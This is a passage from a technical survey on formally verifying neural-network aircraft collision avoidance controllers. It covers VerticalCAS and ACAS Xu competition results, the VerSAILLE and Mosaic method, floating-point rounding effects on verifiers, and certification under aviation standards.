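| Worst | −25.5 | refuted | 0.042 | 0.030 | no entry | 88.7 |
| Worst | −28.5 | refuted | 0.032 | 0.040 | no entry | 79.4 |

The tools agree on every instance they share, and none needed as much as half a second. The hand calculation reproduces all eight verdicts. If the ownship sinks at r ft/s at the start and then accelerates upward at a, its altitude above the intruder after k seconds is

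129 − k·r + a·k²/2

With r = 22.5 and time counted in whole seconds, this is lowest after two or three seconds. The minimum is 102.8 ft for the middle acceleration, 9.4 ft/s², and 97.7 ft for the worst choice, 8.1 ft/s².

The formula also shows that, at a starting rate of −28.5 ft/s, the ownship comes within 96 ft of the intruder's altitude even from the most favorable starting position and with the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, 10.7 ft/s². It cannot avoid the intruder by diving past it either, since it would have to cross 200 ft within one second, so no network could satisfy the property from any start at this rate. At −25.5 ft/s, no network could satisfy it from the half foot of starting positions closest to the intruder. The refutations at these two rates therefore do not show a fault in the networks.

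The proofs require the networks to command a climb at once and keep it up for the next few seconds. An ownship that starts 129 ft above the intruder at −19.5 ft/s comes within 96 ft if it follows "clear of conflict" for one second before climbing.

A refuted instance is not an NMAC either, because the property checks only altitude. When the test ends, τ is 15, so the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. In the last row of the table, an ownship whose climb rate increases to 1,500 ft/min is about 210 ft above the intruder at that point. The instance counts as refuted in the competition because the altitude difference fell below 100 ft several seconds earlier, when the aircraft were still far apart horizontally.

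### How the three tools work, and what VerticalCAS leaves untested

NNV uses CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, for the aircraft's motion, but CORA can also analyze networks itself. It represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which, unlike ordinary zonotopes, allow products and powers of the weights, so their edges can curve. CORA first simulates random flights. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes that flight with sets, because rounding can make a plain simulation wrong. If none do, it tries to prove the property.

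CROWN-Reach comes from the University of Illinois group that developed the open-loop tool α,β-CROWN. Like that tool, it bounds each network's outputs with linear functions of the inputs. It combines these bounds with Taylor models of the physical motion, each of which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the error. If the resulting bounds are too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the starting set and analyzes the parts in parallel. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion, but it passes zonotopes through the networks.

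VerticalCAS needs hardly any of this. Its equations are linear and advance in whole seconds, so there is no differential equation to enclose. The only initial uncertainty is a 4 ft range of altitudes. In the instances it proved, CROWN-Reach checked at every step that the network gives a single advisory for the whole set. All flights in the set then receive the same commands, and the range moves up or down without growing. The problem then reduces to ten small open-loop queries in sequence, without the splitting between advisories that causes most of the difficulty with ACAS Xu.

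Like ACAS Xu, VerticalCAS does switch between networks, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports switching, so their developers wrote special code for this one benchmark. A good result on VerticalCAS therefore doesn't mean a user could load the 45 ACAS Xu networks into either tool and run it.

On harder benchmarks in the same competition, the tools' results differ widely.

| 2026 benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
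|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard network | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no entry | unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no entry |

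The ranking of the tools changes from one problem to the next, and none is always best. These results are probably a better guide to how the tools would perform on ACAS Xu than the VerticalCAS times are, because the sets in these problems grow and bend over many control steps. But none of these problems has discrete advisories, so they don't test the splitting either.

The tools may also have run different pilot models. Suppose the ownship starts at −19.5 ft/s and climbs with the middle acceleration. After ten seconds, it is 286 to 290 ft above the intruder if the pilot stops accelerating on reaching 1,500 ft/min, and 404 to 408 ft above if the pilot never stops. In the 2024 competition, the altitude scale for this instance ended at 300 ft in NNV's plot and at 500 ft in CROWN-Reach's. CROWN-Reach's program may have used the misprinted unit as written, so that the pilot never reaches the advised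 rate. The scale of a plot is weak evidence, however. The verdicts would be the same under either model, because the closest approach comes within the first few seconds.

### Is the worst choice each second the worst sequence?

The property covers every sequence of pilot choices, but each tool followed one fixed rule for making those choices. One bad sequence is still enough to refute the property, so the worst-acceleration flight at −22.5 ft/s refutes it for that starting rate, despite the proof with the middle acceleration. By the benchmark's definition, the property is refuted for three of the four starting rates. For the fourth, −19.5 ft/s, the tools proved it for only two of the many rules a pilot might follow.

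Choosing the worst acceleration each second is a greedy strategy, because each choice is based only on the next step. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) defines the worst acceleration as the one that takes the ownship closer to the intruder or less far away. Whether this strategy produces the most dangerous flight depends on what the networks do.

Suppose the networks command "do not descend" or some form of climb in all ten seconds. A weaker upward acceleration leaves the ownship lower at every later second while it is still sinking. Once it has stopped sinking, the altitude difference no longer shrinks. The weakest acceleration therefore gives the smallest difference, so the greedy rule finds the worst flight.

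The argument fails if the networks change their advice, because a stronger response could then be more dangerous than a weaker one. Suppose a pilot responds with the strongest acceleration instead. After two seconds, the ownship is 111.5 ft above the intruder and climbing at 2 ft/s. The network might then switch to "clear of conflict", which allows the pilot to accelerate downward at 4 ft/s². If the pilot did so for three seconds, the altitude difference would shrink to 99.3 ft, violating the property. Under the greedy rule, the ownship would still be sinking at the two-second mark, so the network would receive a different state as input and might never withdraw the climb advisory.

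Nobody has reported such a flight, and the networks may well keep the climb advisory long enough, but the competition's results don't rule it out. Checking would mean trying at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences per starting rate, because there are at most three choices in each of ten seconds. At JuliaReach's speeds on the two instances it proved, trying them all would take between one and 22 minutes. The obstacle therefore seems to be how the tools accept problems rather than computing time.

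### Earlier competitions

The published VerticalCAS verdicts from 2022 to 2024 do not contradict each other, and the eight answers were the same in 2026, but the basis for calling a result "verified" changed.

In 2022, CORA and NNV settled all eight instances. JuliaReach ran only ten simulations with the middle acceleration, which suggested that the property holds for the two slower descents and fails for the others. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues nevertheless counted JuliaReach, along with CORA and NNV, as having verified the benchmark. POLAR, the fourth participating tool, skipped it because its interface could not express some of the dynamics.

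JuliaReach still relied on simulation a year later, according to the *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). CORA took 0.04 to 0.38 seconds per instance that year, and NNV averaged 3.1 seconds.

The 2024 edition had five tools, the most so far according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). JuliaReach's VerticalCAS results were now reported as verification instead of simulation. CROWN-Reach took part for the first time, as did GoTube, a statistical tool from a company in Vienna. NNV took 2.7 to 3.5 seconds per instance, whether it proved or refuted the property, so much of that time was probably overhead.

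GoTube gave the same eight verdicts in 2.2 to 3.8 seconds each. It samples flights and builds a tube around them that contains all possible flights with a chosen confidence, 90% in the competition. A 10% chance of error is far too high for a collision avoidance system, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that comparing GoTube with the four sound tools may be unfair. On the cart and pole, GoTube was the only tool to report success for the full starting set.

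In 2025, results differed on two benchmarks, a single pendulum and the attitude control of a rigid body, but not on VerticalCAS. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, trace the differences to a new tool, immrax, which models the network as adjusting its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command until the next control step.

In 2026, the three tools other than immrax proved that the pendulum enters its target range in time, but with immrax's continuous control, a simulated pendulum from one corner of the starting set arrives too late. These verdicts can both be correct because they concern different loops around the same network. The disagreement on attitude control may come partly from labeling, because the 2026 results table lists immrax's answer as a refutation while the accompanying text describes a successful verification.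 immrax has no VerticalCAS entry, and NNV did not take part in 2026.

All these tools analyze the system only up to a fixed time. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted that no tool in the competition checked whether the reachable set stops changing, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for HorizontalCAS, and suggested adding this check. A later method removes the time limit without computing reachable sets.

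### From a proved rule to a condition on the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer presented this two-part method at NeurIPS 2024 in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. VerSAILLE turns an existing safety proof into a condition on a network's individual decisions, and Mosaic checks whether the network meets it.

The starting point is a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in which states but leaves the choice among them open. Teuber and colleagues explain it with a car that approaches another car moving at constant speed. A simplified version has a gap p, a closing speed v, and brakes that can reduce the closing speed by B every second. The car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing in, so it can still avoid a crash if

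p > v²/(2B)

The controller decides every T seconds. It may choose acceleration a if the same condition will hold at the next decision:

p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

With a gap of 70 m, a closing speed of 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² leaves a gap of 49 m and requires 48.4 m for braking, so the rule allows it. An acceleration of 3 m/s² leaves 48.5 m but requires 52.9 m, so the rule forbids it. Full braking is always allowed, because it preserves the condition p > v²/(2B) whenever that condition holds.

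A condition that holds at the start and survives every round of the loop is called an invariant. If it also excludes crashes, the system is safe for unlimited time. Differential dynamic logic can express this argument. Its formulas contain programs that mix decisions with differential equations, and the formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of program α. For the cars, the statement to prove has the form

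start → [(controller; motion for up to T seconds)*] p > 0

The star means the loop may repeat any number of times. Because each stretch of motion may end at any moment up to T, the proof also covers the time between decisions. People construct such proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks every step.

This proof concerns the envelope and contains no network. VerSAILLE uses a program called ModelPlex to extract from the envelope a formula that is true exactly when an action is allowed in a given state. The network then has to satisfy one open-loop property:

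if the state satisfies the invariant, the network's output is an allowed action

Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope's safety guarantee also holds for a network with this property. The reasoning is much the same as for the "safeable" advisories that Julian and colleagues tested on VerticalCAS in 2019. VerSAILLE extends it to any system with a proved envelope and represents the curved boundaries of the safe region exactly.

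### How Mosaic handles curved conditions

Open-loop tools accept only linear conditions, while v²/(2B) is quadratic. The formulas also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". For collision avoidance, they contained up to 112 distinct elementary conditions. Mosaic breaks such a formula into queries that an existing tool can answer:

1. It encloses every curved condition between straight-line segments.
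2. It divides the input space into regions in which the same linear conditions apply, and collects all forbidden outputs for each region into one query. A simple expansion of the aircraft formulas could produce up to 39 trillion queries. Mosaic produced about 19,000.
3. It passes each query to nnenum, which returns every region of inputs that seems to violate the condition.
4. It checks each of these regions against the original, curved condition.

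The fourth step is feasible because a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active. Suppose a network must output at least x², and the straight-line version of this condition requires at least x for inputs between 0 and 1. If the network outputs 0.8x for inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, it falls short of x throughout that range, so nnenum reports a violation. But 0.8x is at least x² when x is between 0 and 0.8, so the real condition holds and Mosaic discards the report. This check involves one variable and none of the network's units.

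Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces. In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to

2^(M + N + 2^I)

for M elementary conditions, N ReLU units and I inputs. The number of inputs is by far the most expensive part of this formula. VerticalCAS has three.

### Two networks passed and six failed

For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for vertical advisories. They checked VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, which are much larger than the competition's. The check assumed that the intruder flies level but otherwise covered the full range of inputs: altitude differences up to 8,000 ft, climb rates up to 100 ft/s in either direction, and 6 to 40 seconds until horizontal separation is lost. They left out "clear of conflict" advisories,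 as the earlier work had.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Violating regions | First violation found after (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
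| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The whole analysis took about 28 hours on a laptop processor, most of it spent listing every violating region. A user who only wanted to know whether a network fails could have stopped much earlier, after two and a half minutes in the quickest case. The full list is useful for retraining a network or deciding where a backup controller should take over.

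In one published flight, the network switches from advising a climb at 1,500 ft/min or more to advising a descent at the same rate, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. Such flights matter because a violated condition does not by itself prove a collision.

The proof for "do not climb" depended on Mosaic's final step, because checking the straight-line version of the condition produced violations that turned out not to exist. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the straight-line approximations of Julian and colleagues would not have been enough to prove safety. That is plausible for this network, but the two studies used different approximations, and in the 2019 study, finer segments did not reduce the number of counterexamples.

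The two "safe" results for unlimited time each cover a single network, and a guarantee for a whole flight would require every network that can take over to pass. The "do not climb" network, for example, makes only the decisions that follow that advisory. If it commands a climb, the network for climb advisories makes the next decision, and that network failed. For intruders that climb or descend, a less complete search also found violations in the two networks that had passed for level flight.

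These results neither confirm nor contradict the competition's. The networks are different, and every competition flight begins with the network for "clear of conflict", the one previous advisory missing from the table. The competition also follows flights for only ten seconds, from a four-foot range of altitudes at a single climb rate, while Mosaic covered nearly every encounter with a level intruder. For aircraft, this wider coverage matters more than the unlimited time horizon, since an encounter is over within a minute.

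### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues compared their method, Mosaic, with closed-loop tools on the car example, where unlimited time matters because a drive can last for hours. Mosaic either proved the controller safe or listed all its violations. This took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the size of the network and how finely Mosaic approximated the curves. The closed-loop tools could not guarantee safety for unlimited time.

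The reason is that only full braking is safe at the edge of the invariant, where the gap is just larger than v²/(2B). A closed-loop tool's over-approximation there extends past the edge, into states where even full braking fails. The tool must then either exclude states from which the car could still stop or accept actions that lead to a crash.

Closed-loop tools are much faster on a similar problem when they check only a limited time span. ARCH-COMP has a cruise control benchmark in which the car in front suddenly slows down and the tools check the next five seconds. In 2026, CORA verified this benchmark in 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and JuliaReach in 0.5. The networks, the motion of the front car and the starting states all differ from those in the 2024 study, so the times indicate only the rough scale of the difference. Teuber and colleagues add that the speed of closed-loop tools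 depends heavily on the equations of motion and on how many starting states they have to cover. Their own method can be faster when the equations are difficult and there are many starting states, because it does not compute the motion together with the network.

They also tested a network that steers an airship in changing winds. Like the ACAS Xu networks, it performed very well on average, but Mosaic showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

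The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units each, are only slightly larger than the 270-unit networks that Mosaic handled. But they have five inputs instead of three, which raises 2^I in the worst-case formula from 8 to 32. VerSAILLE would also need a proved envelope for turn advisories, but the one Teuber and colleagues used covers only climbs and descents.

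## What the closed-loop proofs assume about the real aircraft and program

VerSAILLE's proofs hold at every instant of a flight, but several of the ACAS Xu analyses check the distance between the aircraft only when a network makes a decision. All closed-loop proofs rely on simplified models, so they carry over to a real flight only if the aircraft, the sensors and the software behave as the model assumes.

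### Collisions between two checks

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at 2,000 ft/s, and the intruder passes through the center of the collision circle, the area within 500 ft of the ownship. The circle is 1,000 ft wide, so the intruder crosses it in half a second. A program that checks the distance once per second has an even chance of missing this NMAC. If the intruder passes 400 ft to one side of the ownship, it spends 0.3 seconds in the circle, and the program misses the NMAC 70% of the time.

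Clavière and colleagues account for the time between the networks' decisions by computing boxes that contain every flight over a whole time interval. CORA, which computes the aircraft's motion for NNV, can do the same. The HorizontalCAS analysis, the backward search and nnenum's proofs of the ten encounters cover only the moments when the networks decide. The HorizontalCAS result has a large enough margin to cover the time in between, and the ten encounters probably do too.

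Checking for collisions only at whole seconds can miss some, which can undermine a safety proof but not a refutation. The four collisions that Bak and Tran published occur at whole seconds, so more frequent checks would still find them. Their proof for fast ownships is more vulnerable, because two aircraft flying at 1,200 ft/s can close at 2,400 ft/s, and the intruder can then cross the collision circle in 0.42 seconds. The backward search at the HorizontalCAS speeds is much less vulnerable. The closing speed there is at most 385 ft/s, so the search could miss only an intruder whose closest approach is between about 461 and 500 ft.

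The standard way to cover continuous time is to enlarge the sets. Bak and Tran note that they could do this by enlarging the initial set, which in a backward search is the collision circle, and still checking once a second. The closest approach is never more than half a second from a check, and at a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s the distance can change by at most 1,000 ft in that time. Aircraft that are at least 1,500 ft apart at every check therefore never come within 500 ft of each other.

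A circle with a radius of 1,500 ft has nine times the area of the original, so the search would take longer. It could also fail because a network lets an intruder pass at 1,000 ft, which is not a violation. Each cell in the search covers a narrow range of speeds and headings, so the program could instead add only the positions from which the intruder would enter the original circle within the next second. These positions extend the circle into a strip with about three and a half times its area. Bak and Tran did not carry out either version.

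### Rounding in the network

Most verifiers treat a network as an exact function of real numbers. But the computer that runs the network rounds after every operation, usually to a 32-bit floating-point number, which keeps about seven significant digits.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of rounding with the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, the function always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is three millionths larger. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the function never decreases, but the program would still violate that property.

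Rounding can change an advisory in the same way. Suppose the exact scores are 0.50000001 for weak left and 0.50000002 for clear of conflict. Weak left has the lower score, so verification with exact scores would show that the network commands a turn. The next 32-bit number after 0.5 is about 0.50000006, so both scores round to 0.5 and the advisory depends on how the program breaks ties. Rounding errors from earlier layers can even reverse the order of two scores.

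Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because they approve a network right up to the point where the property fails, which leaves no margin for rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier for image classifiers. The property was that small changes to an image never change its classification. Their attack had three steps:

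1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted image that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They changed its pixels by random amounts of up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network misclassified it.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two standard collections, with five programs for running the networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. One program, which uses a fast but less accurate way of multiplying, accounted for 32 of the 82, and another for only 8. So a proof about a network can hold for some programs that run it but not others.

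The slack in an over-approximation gives some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images in one collection but for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could fool CROWN only with a network designed for the purpose. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also constructed networks in which rounding makes the verifier's result wrong.

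In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) made such a network by changing only a few constants in an ordinary network that reads handwritten digits. He added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the changes almost cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 gives 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125.

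The altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. Murray checked it with a verifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been formally verified. The verifier approved 9,549 images, and at least 24 of those approvals were wrong. Since the verifier does no rounding, the errors came entirely from running the network.

None of these experiments used the ACAS Xu networks, which came from ordinary training and so are unlikely to contain huge values that cancel. In the networks he left unaltered, Murray found wrong approvals only for pixel changes of about two millionths or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the ACAS Xu networks are similarly sensitive, rounding would shift the boundary between two advisories by only an inch or two, since two millionths of 60,760 ft is 1.5 inches. By this rough estimate, rounding would matter only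 to a proof with almost no margin.

### Rounding in the verifier

The rounding errors documented on ACAS Xu arise in the verification tools. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) cites a report by ReluVal's developers that Reluplex occasionally gives false counterexamples because of rounding. That report adds to the doubts about some of the property 2 violations from 2017.

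A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because it doesn't supply an input that can be run through the network to check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) addresses this by having Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, write out a proof that a separate program can check.

The proof is a tree. Each branch fixes a ReLU unit as active or inactive, and each leaf shows that the remaining linear conditions contradict each other. Suppose a leaf has the conditions x ≥ 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 2.5. Adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts the third. Finding the right combination of conditions can take a long search, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. The proof does not cover the simplifications Marabou makes before its search.

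According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the tool produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker accepted more than 99.99% of the leaves, and a general-purpose solver confirmed the remaining leaves, of which there were fewer than 150.

Marabou's checker also rounds, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, which computes with exact numbers and can be used to prove programs correct. In tests on ACAS Xu in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), the new checker took about 150 times as long as Marabou's to check complete proofs, and about twice as long when it skipped some steps. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a formal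 proof that the core of the new checker is sound. In that paper's tests, both checkers accepted every proof, so the tests revealed no errors from rounding in Marabou's checker.

An exact checker removes the verifier's rounding errors, but the proof still assumes that the network computes with real numbers, without rounding. To cover the program, a tool has to analyze the program's code, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs containing neural networks or parts of them. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and an ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers.

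Rounding the inputs to a grid avoids the problem for networks with few inputs. In their 2021 paper, Jia and Rinard ran a network on all 860,672 points of such a grid in less than a second. If an engineer does this with the same program and processor that the aircraft uses, the results include every rounding error in the network.

Bak and Tran's backward search has the same advantage, because it also runs the networks instead of analyzing them. But it uses linear programming to decide which grid cells a set of states overlaps, and that calculation may also introduce rounding errors, so in principle the search could miss a cell that the set barely touches.

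### What the aircraft may do in each study

Bak and Tran chose ideal conditions because a safe system should at least be safe when everything works perfectly. This makes a refutation stronger, since the system fails even without bad sensors or slow pilots, but a proof under the same conditions does not cover flights in which something goes slightly wrong.

The next table compares what the main studies allow. One system is much simpler than ACAS Xu, but the table includes it because its intruder actively tries to hit the other aircraft. Genin, Papusha and colleagues analyzed it as a kind of two-dimensional game in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*.

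| Study | Sensor error | Delay | Inexact maneuvers | Maneuvering intruder | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 5% of distance; proof failed | none | ±0.2°/s; proved after retraining | turns of up to 0.2°/s; proved after retraining | yes |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VerticalCAS | none | up to 3 s; proved with a rule against repeated reversals | ±5 ft/s²; proved | none | ownship only |
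| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu | none | exactly 1 s; 90.3% of starts proved | none | none | no |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, ten encounters | none | none | none | none | no |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu | none | none | none | none | yes |
| Sheikhi and Bak, ACAS Xu benchmarks | 100 ft; proposed only | up to 0.25 s; proposed only | ±0.2°/s; proposed only | constant turns; simulated only | yes; simulated only |
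| Genin and colleagues, simplified game | none | none | none | tries to intercept; mostly not proved | yes |

With sensor error, the network may receive a state that differs from the true one, so a tool has to consider every advisory that any possible measurement could produce. This slowed the labeling of the HorizontalCAS cells. In a backward search with 500 ft cells, a position error of up to 100 ft in each direction could place the measured state in any of four position cells when the true state is near the corner of a cell. The program would have to keep the state if the network gives the required advisory for even one of those cells, so it would discard fewer states and have larger sets to follow.

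The real system also copes with uncertainty in ways that the proofs leave out. Jia and Rinard explain that ACAS Xu uses the numerical scores, not just the best advisory, to allow for errors in its measurements. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, ACAS X also uses the scores to choose an action when there are several intruders. In all the closed-loop proofs described here, there is a single intruder, and the network's best score for one state determines the advisory.

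A fixed delay of one control period adds little work. In the model by Clavière and colleagues, the command still in force also selects the network, so the program doesn't need to store anything extra. A variable delay adds more work because the pilot might be following any of several recent advisories. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer tracked the last three. Nine advisories give 729 possible sequences of three, so each position could appear in the analysis up to 729 times instead of nine.

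Inexact turns make the sets grow throughout the flight. If an ownship flying at 500 ft/s turns 0.2 degrees per second too fast for a minute, it ends up 12 degrees off its intended heading and about 3,100 ft to the side. The backward search would also be less precise, because one matrix per advisory could no longer describe the motion.

Julian and Kochenderfer explain why their proofs allow much less variation than the tables behind the networks. The HorizontalCAS table allows for intruders that turn at up to 1 degree per second, but it balances unlikely collisions against extra alerts. A proof fails if a collision is possible at all. The limits for VerticalCAS are wider. When the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by 5 ft/s², the proof still guaranteed an altitude difference of 101 ft at the moment the aircraft lost horizontal separation. At 6 ft/s², the guarantee fell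 to 12 ft and the proof failed.

If the intruder can maneuver freely, the ownship needs a safe response to every choice the intruder makes. Genin and colleagues gave the ownship slightly more acceleration than the intruder so that the ownship had a chance of escaping. Their network had only two hidden layers of 16 units. They divided the possible states into 23.2 million cells. Of these, 185,000 were critical, meaning that the ownship could still escape but only with the right action. They proved the network's choices safe in 21,400 critical cells and found a wrong choice in over 90% of the other critical cells.

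A wrong choice in a critical state does not always lead to a collision, because the intruder may not make the maneuvers that would cause one. Critical states also occurred in only 9.9% of randomly sampled flights. A small network can therefore perform well in simulation even if it chooses wrongly in most critical states.

When aircraft change altitude, the analysis has to cover all 45 ACAS Xu networks instead of five. This only doubles the number of starting cells for the backward search. But both Bak and Tran's analysis and the HorizontalCAS proof use a very simple model of vertical motion, in which the time to loss of vertical separation falls by exactly one second every second until it reaches zero. If one aircraft levels off or starts to climb faster, that time can suddenly change, and neither proof covers such a flight.

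### The prototype and the standard

The standard for ACAS Xu is RTCA's DO-386 in the United States and EUROCAE's 2020 standard in Europe. The standardized system looks up its advisories in tables, and Clavière and colleagues describe the networks as an alternative design. Julian and Kochenderfer call the networks prototypes trained on an early version of the table. The certified tables are larger and divide the time to loss of vertical separation differently.

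This explains the words "Early Prototype" in the title of Bak and Tran's paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The paper does not discuss the wording, but without those two words, a reader could wrongly conclude that the standardized system steers aircraft into collisions.

The title also attributes the danger to the compression, which the paper does not establish. The early table might command the same turns. Replaying the four flights with the table in place of the networks would test this, but outside researchers can't do it. Jia and Rinard asked the networks' developers for the training data, but the developers said they could not release it for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard had to build a substitute table from the HorizontalCAS code, and it covers only speeds of 50 to 200 ft/s.

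### Proofs as evidence for certification

Clavière and colleagues explain why aviation standards make neural networks hard to certify. Under ARP-4754A, which covers the development of whole aircraft systems, engineers break down a system's requirements into a complete specification for each component. DO-178C then requires evidence that each piece of software implements its specification exactly. A network trained on examples has no such specification, and even if it had one, training would not guarantee that the network met it.

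Jia and Rinard's experiment illustrates the second problem. Rounding the inputs makes a complete specification possible, because the network can be required to match the table at every grid point. But their larger network's action differed from the table's at 1.46% of the points, or about 12,600. The network would need a less strict specification to pass, and someone would have to justify each difference.

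Clavière and colleagues chose instead to prove a property of the whole system, but such a proof still has to fit into a safety assessment based on probabilities. They give the example of a requirement that limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight can rule out failures only in encounters where it does. If one intruder in ten turns, engineers need other evidence for those encounters, as well as data to show that the figure is one in ten.
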